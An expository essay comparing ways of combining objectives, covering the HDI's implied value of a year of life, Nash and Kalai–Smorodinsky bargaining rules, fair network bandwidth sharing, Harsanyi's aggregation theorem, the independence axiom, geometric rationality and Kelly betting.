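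UNDP takes the logarithm of income before scaling it between the minimum and maximum, because it assumes that each extra dollar adds less to what people can do. Doubling a country's income therefore adds 0.105 to the income index at any level below the maximum. The effect on the geometric mean depends on the percentage gain in that index, which is 30 per cent when income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 and 12 per cent when it rises from $30,000 to $60,000.

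### The implied value of a year of life

The formula has an exchange rate between life expectancy and income, as every such index does. Let L be life expectancy, Y income per person and m the minimum income.

1. One more year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20) of its value.
2. One more dollar raises the income index by about 1/(Y × ln(Y/m)) of its value.
3. A year of life therefore counts as much as Y × ln(Y/m)/(L − 20) dollars a year per person, as long as the changes are small.

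When income is close to the minimum, ln(Y/m) is close to zero, and so is the value of a year of life. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) found that the 2010 index valued an extra year at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was 460 times the poorest's. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would increase the country's HDI.

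Zimbabwe's figure is so low because its income was $176, just above the minimum of $163 used at the time. With a life expectancy of 47, the formula above gives about $0.50. A minimum of $100 would have raised that to about $3.70, and an arithmetic mean with the original limits would have given about $18. Ravallion also attributes most of the fall in the value of a year of life to the geometric mean, but notes that switching to it would have mattered less with other limits. The switch lowered this value in all but eight of the 169 countries.

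Rodríguez (2010), head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and not welfare. Because societies also value other things, he thought it was a mistake to read the index's trade-offs as the value of a life. In his view, the large differences between countries show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries.

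He also replied to the complaint that the new formula makes Africa look worse. Sub-Saharan Africa's HDI was 62.3 per cent of the world average under the new formula, and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one. He thought this difference of 1.8 percentage points hardly changed the general picture.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that a trade-off is just the ratio of the weights on two components, so anyone assessing an index needs to know it. UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old one's rates of substitution, which are also trade-offs. Ravallion also pointed out that the weight on longevity had fallen, so the low values weren't only a result of how the index treats income.

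Ravallion has the stronger argument. Even if the HDI measures only capabilities, the 2010 formula implies that 51 cents a year did as much for a Zimbabwean's capabilities as another year of life. Rodríguez's point about rich countries helps explain the $9,000 but not the 51 cents.

By contrast, the index overvalued schooling. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that it valued an extra year of school at many times its economic return. He proposed using an index by Chakravarty instead, which can, for example, add the square roots of the components. Adding square roots would have valued a year of life in Zimbabwe in 2010 at about $3, and a zero on one component wouldn't have made the whole score zero. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI ranks countries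 more sensibly.

### The index in 2026

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) says the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. India's score reached 0.700, the threshold for "high human development". Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) reports that this score reflects a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332 per person.

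With these figures, the 2025 formula gives 0.699, which matches the published score to within rounding. An arithmetic mean of the three indices would give 0.704. UNDP therefore appears to have kept the geometric mean and the same limits.

With those limits, a year of life in India counts as much as about $910 of annual income per person, or 9 per cent of average income. In a country with an income of $700 and a life expectancy of 58, it counts as much as $36, or 5 per cent. The value of a year of life still differs widely between rich and poor countries, but the lower minimum income avoids values as extreme as Zimbabwe's in 2010. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score. Nine countries were above that limit in 2023, and any of them could have given up all its income above the limit for a tiny gain in life expectancy and raised its HDI.

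## How does the product's choice compare with that of other rules?

A client who dislikes the product's choice of 5.77 pages per hour could consider other rules. One rule makes the smaller of the two objectives as large as possible, which on the translator's frontier means making them equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each objective by its best available value and picks the frontier point where the two fractions are equal. The translator's best values are 10 and 100, so this rule picks the point where x/10 = y/100.

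The table compares these rules with the equal-weighted sum and the product. Each of the last three columns shows the answers after one change to the problem. All the answers are on the original scales.

| Rule | Original problem | Accuracy scored out of 10 | Accuracy counts only above 40 | Hurried translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | (0.5, 99.75) | (5, 75) | (0.5, 99.75) | (0, 100) |
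| Largest product | (5.77, 66.7) | (5.77, 66.7) | (4.47, 80) | (3.33, 44.4) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.18, 61.8) | (6.18, 61.8) | (4.79, 77.1) | (3.82, 38.2) |
| Largest minimum | (9.51, 9.51) | (6.18, 61.8) | (7.26, 47.3) | (7.30, 7.30) |

Changing the units affects the sum and the largest minimum but not the other two rules. Moving the zero point affects every rule except the sum, so each of the four rules is affected by at least one of these changes.

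On the hurried translator's non-convex set, every rule except the sum picks a point between the ends, though on some other non-convex sets the product has two peaks. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the largest minimum each pick a single point on any unbroken, downward-sloping frontier that runs from axis to axis, because one number rises from zero while the other falls to zero, and the two cross exactly once. If the options are a short list, the two fractions may not be equal for any option, and the client then has to look for the option whose smaller fraction is largest.

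### From the sum to the largest minimum

The sum, the product and the largest minimum belong to one family of rules. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, use it to share out capacity on a computer network. For each objective u, the formula adds

u^(1−α) / (1−α)

or ln u if α = 1. (Subtracting the constant 1/(1−α) from the first expression doesn't change the choice, and the result approaches ln u as α approaches 1.)

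The number α controls how much extra weight the formula gives the lower objective. At a point (x, y), one more unit of x is worth (y/x)^α units of y. This value is always 1 when α = 0, which gives the sum, and y/x when α = 1, which gives the product. If α = 100 and y is just 10 per cent larger than x, a unit of x is worth nearly 14,000 units of y. Mo and Walrand prove that the choice approaches the point with the largest minimum as α grows.

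| α | Choice with accuracy out of 100 | Choice with accuracy out of 10, on the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 99.75) | (5, 75) |
| 0.5 | (2.84, 91.9) | (5.57, 69.0) |
| 1 | (5.77, 66.7) | (5.77, 66.7) |
| 2 | (8.18, 33.1) | (5.94, 64.7) |
| 10 | (9.35, 12.5) | (6.12, 62.5) |
| Very large | (9.51, 9.51) | (6.18, 61.8) |

Only α = 1 gives the same answer in both columns. For any other α, multiplying an objective by k multiplies its term by k^(1−α), which has the same effect as changing its weight.

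The client then has to justify the units or choose weights to correct for them. This is less of a problem when both objectives are in the same unit, such as the data rates of two connections.

### Sharing a network

Suppose a network has two links, each with a capacity of 1. One long flow of data crosses both links, and each link also carries a short flow of its own. If the long flow gets a rate of r, each short flow can get 1 − r.

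| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest sum of logarithms | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Largest minimum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Maximizing the sum gives the long flow no traffic because each unit it carries displaces two units of short traffic. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the three rates, so maximizing either gives the same choice, which engineers call proportionally fair. In a move from that choice to any other feasible one, the percentage changes in the rates never add up to more than zero. For example, moving to equal rates raises the long flow by 50 per cent and lowers each short flow by 25 per cent, for a total of zero. The reverse move gives a total of +33 per cent.

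Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that simple rules for adjusting each flow can lead a network to this outcome. In one version, each sender steadily raises its rate by a fixed amount while cutting it in proportion to the product of its rate and the congestion along its route. The two adjustments balance when the rate is inversely proportional to the congestion. The long flow crosses two equally congested links, so it gets a rate of 1/3, half the 2/3 that each short flow gets.

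Mo and Walrand's senders reach the same outcome without signals from the network. Each sender adjusts its traffic to keep a fixed number of its own packets waiting in queues. In a simulation with five connections of different lengths, the fastest got about 1.3 times the throughput of the slowest, compared with 3.1 times under a standard internet protocol. Because all five shared a single bottleneck, where every α above zero gives equal rates, the simulation supports their method of control but not the choice of α = 1.

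The rules differ more on longer networks. *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2000) works out the rates for a chain of L links, with one long flow crossing all of them and one short flow on each. The long flow gets 1/(L + 1) under proportional fairness and 1/2 under the largest minimum. With ten links, total throughput is about 9.2 under proportional fairness and 5.5 under the largest minimum.

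This comparison assumes a fixed set of flows that never end. When documents arrive at random and leave when their transfer finishes, Massoulié and Roberts find that maximizing the smallest share performs better on this kind of network. Long transfers that get a small share stay longer, so more of them accumulate. They also argue that fairness should be a secondary concern, because users notice how long a download takes but can't tell whether the network divided its capacity fairly. Giving priority to short documents improved performance considerably more than sharing equally.

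### Rules that can reach every point

Sums and products can both miss points on the frontier. A weighted Tchebycheff rule can reach all of them. It measures how far an option falls short of the best value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and makes the larger result as small as possible. For the translator, the number to minimise is the larger of

a(10 − x) and b(100 − y)

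The hurried translator's point (3, 49), which no weighted sum picks, has shortfalls of 7 and 51, so it scores exactly 1 with a = 1/7 and b = 1/51. Any option with different values that scored 1 or less would be at least as fast and at least as accurate, so it would dominate (3, 49). That is impossible because (3, 49) is on the frontier. The same argument works for every frontier point with two positive shortfalls. To include the ends of the frontier, the client can measure shortfalls from values slightly better than the best, such as 11 and 101.

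The disadvantage is that the score has a kink where the two weighted shortfalls are equal, which is usually where the best point is. Software that searches by following slopes has trouble with kinks. A programmer can remove the kink by minimising a new variable t and requiring both weighted shortfalls to be at most t. But *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) points out that these extra requirements can be non-convex even if the original constraints were convex, which makes the problem harder to solve.

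The rule can also produce ties between a frontier point and a worse one. If the software's maximum speed is 8 pages per hour, and the client measures the shortfall in speed from 9 with a = 100 and b = 1, then (8, 36) and (8, 10) both score 100. Adding a small multiple of the total shortfall breaks the tie, but the client must also choose that multiple.

A smoother alternative is to minimise a(10 − x)^p + b(100 − y)^p. With p = 1 this is the weighted sum, and as p grows it approaches the Tchebycheff rule. For the hurried translator, p = 2 is enough: a/b = 102 gives (3, 49), and other ratios give each remaining point between the ends. Other frontiers need a higher p. Neussel and Stein give a formula for a large enough p, but the user must first state the steepest trade-off of interest and how close an approximation is good enough.

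These methods are useful for exploring a frontier, but they don't select a point until someone chooses the weights, and different weights can lead to almost any point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the special case in which the best values determine the weights, here 1/10 and 1/100.

### When more options leave someone worse off

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced one of Nash's conditions and got a different rule. They objected to the product because it can leave someone worse off when the options improve.

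Suppose two people can reach any pair of gains in the set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The product is largest at (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose more deals become possible, and the corners become (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Whatever positive gain the first person demands, the second can now get more than before. If the first demands 0.9, for example, the most the second can get rises from 0.3 to 0.73. Yet the product is now largest at (1, 0.7), so the second person's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

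The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both people 0.769 in the larger set, so both benefit. It replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Nalebuff's *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* states a simple version of monotonicity, in which neither person should lose if the set grows but each person's best value stays the same. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. We can follow the short proof for two people with gains of x and 100 − x².

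1. Divide the gains by their best values, 10 and 100. The frontier is now v = 1 − u², and the fractions are equal at (0.618, 0.618).
2. Consider the smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.618, 0.618) and (1, 0). It is symmetric, so the rule must pick (0.618, 0.618).
3. Put the other options back. Both best values are still 1, so neither person may lose. Nobody can gain from (0.618, 0.618) without the other losing, so the rule still picks it.

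In the original units, this is (6.18, 61.8).

### What the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives up

Rachmilevitch points out in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, given Nash's other conditions, the product is the only rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies monotonicity. No rule that meets those other conditions can satisfy both, so choosing between the two rules means deciding which condition to give up.

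In the example above, it is reasonable for the second person to lose a little, because moving from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7) lowers that person's gain by 7 per cent and raises the first person's by 33 per cent. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* generalises this into a condition: when the set grows, the total gain must rise if the lowest gain falls, and the lowest gain must rise if the total falls. The example meets this condition, since the lowest gain falls by 0.05 and the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7. The product always meets it for two people, but not always for three or more.

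The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can break it. Suppose two people can both gain 1, which is the most either can get. The rule picks (1, 1). Then an option worth (2, 0) becomes available, along with mixtures of it and the old options. The first person's best value doubles, and the rule now picks (1.33, 0.67). The total is still 2, but the second person loses a third of their gain because of an option that gives them nothing. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the best values stay the same. Maximizing the product still picks (1, 1).

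One can defend independence of irrelevant alternatives by pointing out that nobody proposes to use (2, 0), so it shouldn't affect the deal. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects that removing options can change the balance of bargaining power even if the chosen deal is still available. That is possible, but whether it happens depends on how people bargain. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, (2, 0) gives the first person no lasting advantage, since the offers still approach (1, 1) as the rounds get shorter.

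The translator's client has a similar reason to hesitate over the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If the software can't exceed 8 pages per hour, the product's choice doesn't change, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice drops from 6.18 pages per hour to 5.54, even though the client never wanted to go faster than 8.

Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, defends the product without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. He calls an outcome unfair if both people would be better off in some other available outcome with their places swapped. To apply this test, an arbitrator needs a common scale for the two people's gains, and usually doesn't have one. Mariotti proves that the product is the only scale-invariant rule that passes the test whatever the true scale is.

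Suppose one unit of the first person's gain is worth 10.75 of the second's. On the common scale, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is then (66.4, 61.8) and the product's is (62.1, 66.7). The product's outcome is better for whoever does best, at 66.7 against 66.4, and for whoever does worst, at 62.1 against 61.8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome can't be better in both ways at any scale, because it would then have a higher product than the outcome chosen for having the highest. This holds even if different people do best in the two outcomes, since swapping two numbers doesn't change their product.

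The proof also covers non-convex sets, but it assumes that the two people's gains are comparable in principle and that it shouldn't matter who gets which gain. The proof doesn't help the translator's client much, because swapping speed and accuracy has no meaning.

### Nearer the sum or the equal split?

For two people with a convex set of possible gains, the product's choice lies between the point with the largest sum and the point where the smaller gain is largest. Rachmilevitch's 2015 paper, *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argues that this compromise is biased towards the sum.

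In later work, Rachmilevitch finds that the product's choice can fall on either side of a midpoint between the largest sum and the equal split of utility. Two people divide a pie of size 1. The sum is largest where their marginal utilities are equal, and the equal split is where their utilities are equal. He defines the midpoint as the division where utility minus marginal utility is the same for both. At the product's division, both people have the same ratio of marginal utility to utility. If that ratio is below 1, the product's division is on the sum's side of the midpoint, and if it is above 1, it is on the equal split's side.

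Suppose two people divide a pie, and the first person's utility is the square root of their share while the second's is the fourth root of theirs. Equalizing their utilities gives the first person 0.618 of the pie, maximizing the product gives 0.667, and maximizing the sum gives 0.690. The product's choice is therefore closer to the sum's than to the equal-utility one. The ratio here is 0.75, the total of the two exponents, ½ and ¼.

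But this test depends on the unit we choose for the pie. Treating the whole pie as 1 is natural, but if the pie weighs half a kilogram and we measure the shares in kilograms, marginal utility doubles and utility stays the same. The ratio becomes 1.5, so the same division now counts as nearer to the equal split.

With three people, the product's choice need not lie between those of the other two rules. Suppose the three value the whole pie at 10, 4 and 1, and value each part of it in proportion. Maximizing the sum gives the whole pie to the first person. Equalizing utilities gives each person a utility of about 0.74. Maximizing the product gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person's utility is about 1.33, which is more than under either of the other rules.

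### Equal gains or equal sacrifices

Nalebuff's objection comes from a negotiation with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. A deal would save $5 million on ingredients. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that it valued money less and so needed more to gain the same utility. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that valued money so little could easily give up the $4 million. The larger company was measuring each side's gain relative to no deal, while Nalebuff's side was measuring each side's sacrifice relative to getting the full $5 million.

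He shows that the same conflict affects Nash's conditions. Abe and Bea are sharing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe has had enough after two-thirds. Each person's utility rises in proportion to the amount they get and reaches 1 when they have as much as they want.

| Rule | Abe's share | Abe's utility | Bea's share | Bea's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of gains | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
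| Nash's conditions applied to sacrifices | 1/3 | 0.50 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 0.60 | 3/5 | 0.60 |

Abe's half of the serving depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives. If he wanted the whole serving, he and Bea would be in the same position and get half each. That split is still available when he wants less, so he still gets half. Nalebuff finds this unsettling, because Abe gets credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids the conflict, since two people who each get 60 per cent of their ideal also each give up 40 per cent. Dividing the utilities by their best values and maximising the sum also avoids it, because the largest total gain is also the smallest total sacrifice.

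The objection is weaker than the table suggests. To get the second row, Nalebuff has to add imaginary outcomes in which Abe does worse than with no deal, and he then argues that nobody should use such outcomes. He also acknowledges that the two starting points differ, because the talks can end with no deal but Abe and Bea usually can't both have their ideal. This difference favours measuring gains when the question is what people would accept, but it matters less to an arbitrator who is trying to be fair.

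Experiments haven't settled which comparison people prefer. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which people divided tokens that were worth more to one person than to the other and ended up closer to equal sacrifices. In one game from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, three of the nine reported negotiations ended in exactly equal gains and five came close.

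## Does the product still make sense when outcomes are uncertain?

Suppose Ana and Ben can each gain 4 for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 1. On average, each would gain 5.5 from the toss.

Multiplying the averages gives 30.25, compared with 16 for a certain (4, 4). But the product is 10 whichever way the coin lands, so the average product is only 10. Whether the toss looks better than (4, 4) therefore depends on whether we average before or after multiplying.

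A third possibility is to average the logarithms. When outcomes are certain, ln x + ln y ranks them in the same order as xy, but when they are uncertain, the averages of the two can give different rankings. The last row of this table adds a toss that gives both people 1 or both people 7.

| Option | Product of the averages | Average product | Average of ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | 16 | 16 | 2.77 |
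| (10, 1) or (1, 10) | 30.25 | 10 | 2.30 |
| (1, 1) or (7, 7) | 16 | 25 | 1.95 |

Each column has a different winner.

Under Nash's rule, we average before multiplying because the rule applies to utilities. But when the product is itself the quantity the chooser wants, we have to multiply first. For example, if the translator's accuracy score is the percentage of usable pages, a coin toss between (2, 96) and (8, 36) gives either 1.92 or 2.88 usable pages per hour, an average of 2.4. Multiplying the average speed by the average accuracy would give 3.3, which is too high.

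### The independence axiom

Expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, describes someone who gives each outcome a number and picks the lottery with the highest average. Someone who maximises the average of xy or the average of ln x + ln y fits this description, but someone who maximises the product of the averages of x and y doesn't.

They break the independence axiom. This axiom requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery that gives C with some probability and A otherwise is at least as good as one that gives C with the same probability and B otherwise. The idea is that if C happens, the difference between A and B doesn't matter, and if C doesn't happen, A is at least as good.

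Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, illustrate the conflict using a choice between the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a product of zero. A coin toss between them gives averages of (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, so a chooser who multiplies averages prefers the toss to getting either outcome for certain.

1. Getting (1, 0) for certain is the same as getting (1, 0) on heads and (1, 0) on tails. The toss replaces one of these with (0, 1). If the toss is better than (1, 0), independence implies that (0, 1) is better than (1, 0).
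2. By the same reasoning, if the toss is better than (0, 1), then (1, 0) is better than (0, 1).
3. These conclusions contradict each other.

The argument applies to any rule that picks only the even split in this problem, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Peitler and Schlag recommend dividing each person's gain by the most that person could gain from a deal acceptable to everyone, then adding the results. That rule gives the toss and each of its two outcomes the same score.

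### After the coin lands

If Ana and Ben multiply averages, they choose the toss over (4, 4). If the toss then gives Ana 10 and Ben 1, the product is 10, so by the same rule they should now prefer (4, 4), whose product is 16, if they can still get it. The same is true if the coin lands the other way.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues against treating the axiom as a requirement of rationality, describes how someone could exploit such a change of mind. Suppose the pair start with (4, 4), and a trader charges each of them 0.1 to swap it for the toss. The product of their averages rises from 16 to 29.16, so they accept. After the coin lands, the trader offers to swap back for another 0.1 each. The product rises from 8.91 to 14.44, so they accept again. They end up with (3.8, 3.8), which is what they started with minus the two charges.

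This requires (4, 4) to be available after the toss. But even if it isn't, the pair have ranked the toss above (4, 4) and both of its possible results below (4, 4). This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if its result is better whatever happens. Decision theorists find this principle compelling, according to *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018).

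Refusing the toss also has a drawback, because Ana and Ben both prefer it before the coin lands. Each expects 5.5 from the toss and only 4 from the alternative. A group that averages products or logarithms would overrule them both.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum avoids both problems. With equal weights, (10, 1) and (1, 10) both total 11, while (4, 4) totals 8, so the group chooses the toss and still prefers the result to (4, 4) after the coin lands.

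Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a group must use a weighted sum if it meets three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the expected-utility axioms.
- The group's preferences obey them too.
- The group respects unanimity. It is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and it prefers one of them if somebody does and nobody prefers the other.

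Peitler and Schlag note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later writers proved the theorem in several other ways. For two people whose utilities can vary independently, the main steps are:

1. If two lotteries give Ana the same expected utility and Ben the same expected utility, both people are indifferent, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on Ana's expected utility u and Ben's expected utility v.
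2. Take any two lotteries and toss a coin to decide between them. Ana's expected utility is then halfway between its values for the two lotteries. The same is true of Ben's and the group's.
3. The group's utility therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two pairs (u, v), so it must have the form au + bv + c.
4. Raising one person's utility without lowering the other's must make the group better off, so a and b are positive.

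The product fails at step 2. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0.25, although it is zero at both ends.

Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, concludes that a group that favours equal utilities must give up either expected-utility rationality or respect for unanimity. It gives up rationality in this sense if it multiplies its members' expected utilities, and respect for unanimity if it instead takes the expected value of the product of their utilities.

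Mongin and Pivato describe a compromise by Fleurbaey that respects unanimity only when there is no risk or when everyone gains equally in every outcome. For each outcome, the group finds the gain that would be just as good if everyone received it, then averages those gains. If the group ranks certain outcomes by their product, this equal gain is √(xy). The toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10) scores 3.16, and (4, 4) scores 4. The toss between (1, 1) and (7, 7) also scores 4, which matches Ana's and Ben's views, since each expects a gain of 4 from either option. The group would value that toss too highly if it averaged xy, and too little if it averaged ln x + ln y.

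Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the group still needs a way to compare Ana's gains with Ben's, a comparison that multiplying was meant to avoid.

The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether these utilities measure well-being. Suppose Ben prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. His utility must then rise more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. But he may prefer the certain $500 only because he dislikes risk, even if each $500 would improve his life by the same amount. The objection applies equally to a product of expected utilities.

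Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which two people agree to a bet only because they disagree about who is likely to win. The winner gains 20 and the loser loses 10. Each person thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, so both expect to gain 8. When two people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group ranking generally cannot meet all three conditions. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, studies rules for such cases that rank options by a weighted product of expected utilities, with weights that depend on people's beliefs.

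### Weights that change with the problem

The point that maximises the product over a convex set also maximises some weighted sum. This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem requires the same weights for every choice. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a paper on combining preferences in machine learning, stresses that the weights can't depend on the situation. The weights implied by the product do depend on it, because they are determined by the point that maximises the product.

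Changing the weights can make people worse off on average. Suppose a coin flip determines whether Ana and Ben will face the frontier y = 100 − x² or the frontier y = 100 − x²/4. They can wait for the result and then maximize the product of their gains, or agree beforehand on a plan for both cases that maximizes the product of their average gains.

| When they multiply | First frontier | Second frontier | Average |
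|---|---|---|---|
| After the coin lands | (5.77, 66.7) | (11.55, 66.7) | (8.66, 66.7) |
| Before, for the whole plan | (3.65, 86.7) | (14.61, 46.7) | (9.13, 66.7) |

Compared with waiting, the plan gives Ana more on average and Ben the same. Ana gets more on the second frontier, where Ben gives up less for each unit she gains, and Ben gets more on the first. The plan treats one unit for Ana as worth 7.3 units for Ben on both frontiers. If they wait, that figure is 11.55 on the first frontier and 5.77 on the second, so they miss this trade between the frontiers.

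### Is it a preference or a procedure?

One defence of the product is that Nash's rule is a procedure for reaching agreement, whereas Peitler and Schlag's result is about an arbitrator who ranks every lottery and picks the best one. Two people can agree to toss a coin without having a joint ranking of the results. Once the coin gives Ana 10, she has no reason to swap it for 4, and the trader needs her consent to make the exchange.

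This answers the trader's trick when two people bargain, but it doesn't help the translator's client. The client is one person who has to rank combinations of speed and accuracy, and no one else can veto a change of mind.

A second defence is that randomising can be fair. Mongin and Pivato describe Mark Machina's example of a mother with one gift and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the gift to either child outright. A sum with equal weights gives all three options the same value, so it can't explain her preference. Peter Diamond had used a similar example against Harsanyi in 1967.

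Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replaced independence with assumptions that allow for this kind of fairness. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries but its members disagree about which is better, it prefers a mixture to either. It is also indifferent between a mixture with chances of ¾ and ¼ and the same mixture with the chances reversed. Together with unanimity and expected utility for the individuals, this leads to a formula of the form

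αu + βv + γu² + δv² + εuv

where u and v are the expected utilities of two people, and the Greek letters are constants. The product of expected utilities is the case where only the last term remains.

Harsanyi replied that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Sen objected that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what those standards are. The mother's preference seems reasonable, but if she multiplied the averages again after each toss, she would never hand over the gift. Once the coin favours one child, giving that child the gift has a product of zero, while another toss has a product of 0.25.

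She can avoid this by committing to the first result. *On The Independence Axiom* relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows from two assumptions about choices over time: people carry out their plans, and at each stage they consider only what can still happen. Someone who drops the second assumption can violate independence and still refuse the trader's final offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this approach resolute choice.

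Ana and Ben could instead predict their change of mind. If they know they would pay to switch back to (4, 4), they won't pay for the toss. This protects them from the trader, but they give up a toss they both wanted.

Commitment is easier to justify if Ana and Ben keep the weights implied by their original choice. When their options are (4, 4) and the two results of the toss, the product is highest at (5.5, 5.5), where the implied weights are equal. After the coin lands, the result has a total of 11, against 8 for (4, 4), so keeping it still gives the higher weighted sum. More generally, if a plan maximises the product over a convex set, each part of the plan maximises the weighted sum, using the weights implied by the whole plan. Ana and Ben can therefore use the product once to set the weights, then stay consistent by using the weighted sum for later decisions.

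### The debate over "geometric rationality"

Scott Garrabrant started a debate about these questions with a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2022. In *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant uses "geometric rationality" for methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, found by raising each value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. Nash's product fits this description if we imagine having an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, because the geometric average of their expected utilities is then √(uv).

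Garrabrant accepts that such a rule violates independence, and defends it with the example of a married couple. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. We can add some numbers for their gains:

| Place | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

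If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the product favours Boston. When there is also an 80 per cent chance of the job in California, the product favours Atlanta as the fallback. The average gains are (2, 9) with Boston as the fallback, for a product of 18, and (2.4, 8.4) with Atlanta, for a product of about 20.2. Bob already does well in the more likely case, so the couple plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through.

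Independence rules out this reversal, but many couples would think it fair. The best argument for Garrabrant's side is that a weighted sum can't represent a preference for compromise when the trade-off is linear, such as when two people divide $100 and each values every dollar equally. There may be no weights that both would accept in advance.

Critics' best reply is that this is a rule for making collective decisions, not a new standard of rational preference. If a group's preferences must meet the usual standards, Harsanyi's theorem still implies a weighted sum of its members' utilities. One critic added that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might make both better off. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should maximise the total if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but the example assumes that they can't.

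The couple can follow their plan without violating independence. If they add their gains and give Alice's 3.5 times the weight of Bob's, California scores 17, Atlanta 16 and Boston 12, so the weighted sum leads to the same plan. The product implies these weights for the whole plan, and it is useful because it gives the couple a way to agree on them. But the critics are right that, once the weights are fixed, the couple can follow ordinary expected-utility theory. They would violate it only if they recalculated the weights for each new set of options.

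### Why Kelly betting uses a logarithm

*The Geometric Expectation* treats Nash bargaining and Kelly betting as examples of the same pattern. Kelly betting means staking the amount that maximises the average logarithm of one's wealth. The two formulas are similar, but the logarithm has a different justification in each.

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that wins 60 per cent of the time. Staking a fraction f of the gambler's wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many bets, about 60 per cent win, so the growth factor per bet approaches

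(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

The logarithm of this is 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.2.

| Share of wealth staked | Average return per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

Staking everything on every bet has the highest average return, but that average depends on the rare gamblers who keep winning. A gambler who does this has a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving ten bets.

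The logarithm appears because each result multiplies the wealth left by the one before. The gambler has only one objective, so there is nothing to balance. If the gambler instead staked a fixed £10 each time and could always afford the next bet, the gains would add up, and the average gain per bet would determine the long-run result. Ana's and Ben's gains don't compound with each other, so this argument doesn't justify multiplying them.

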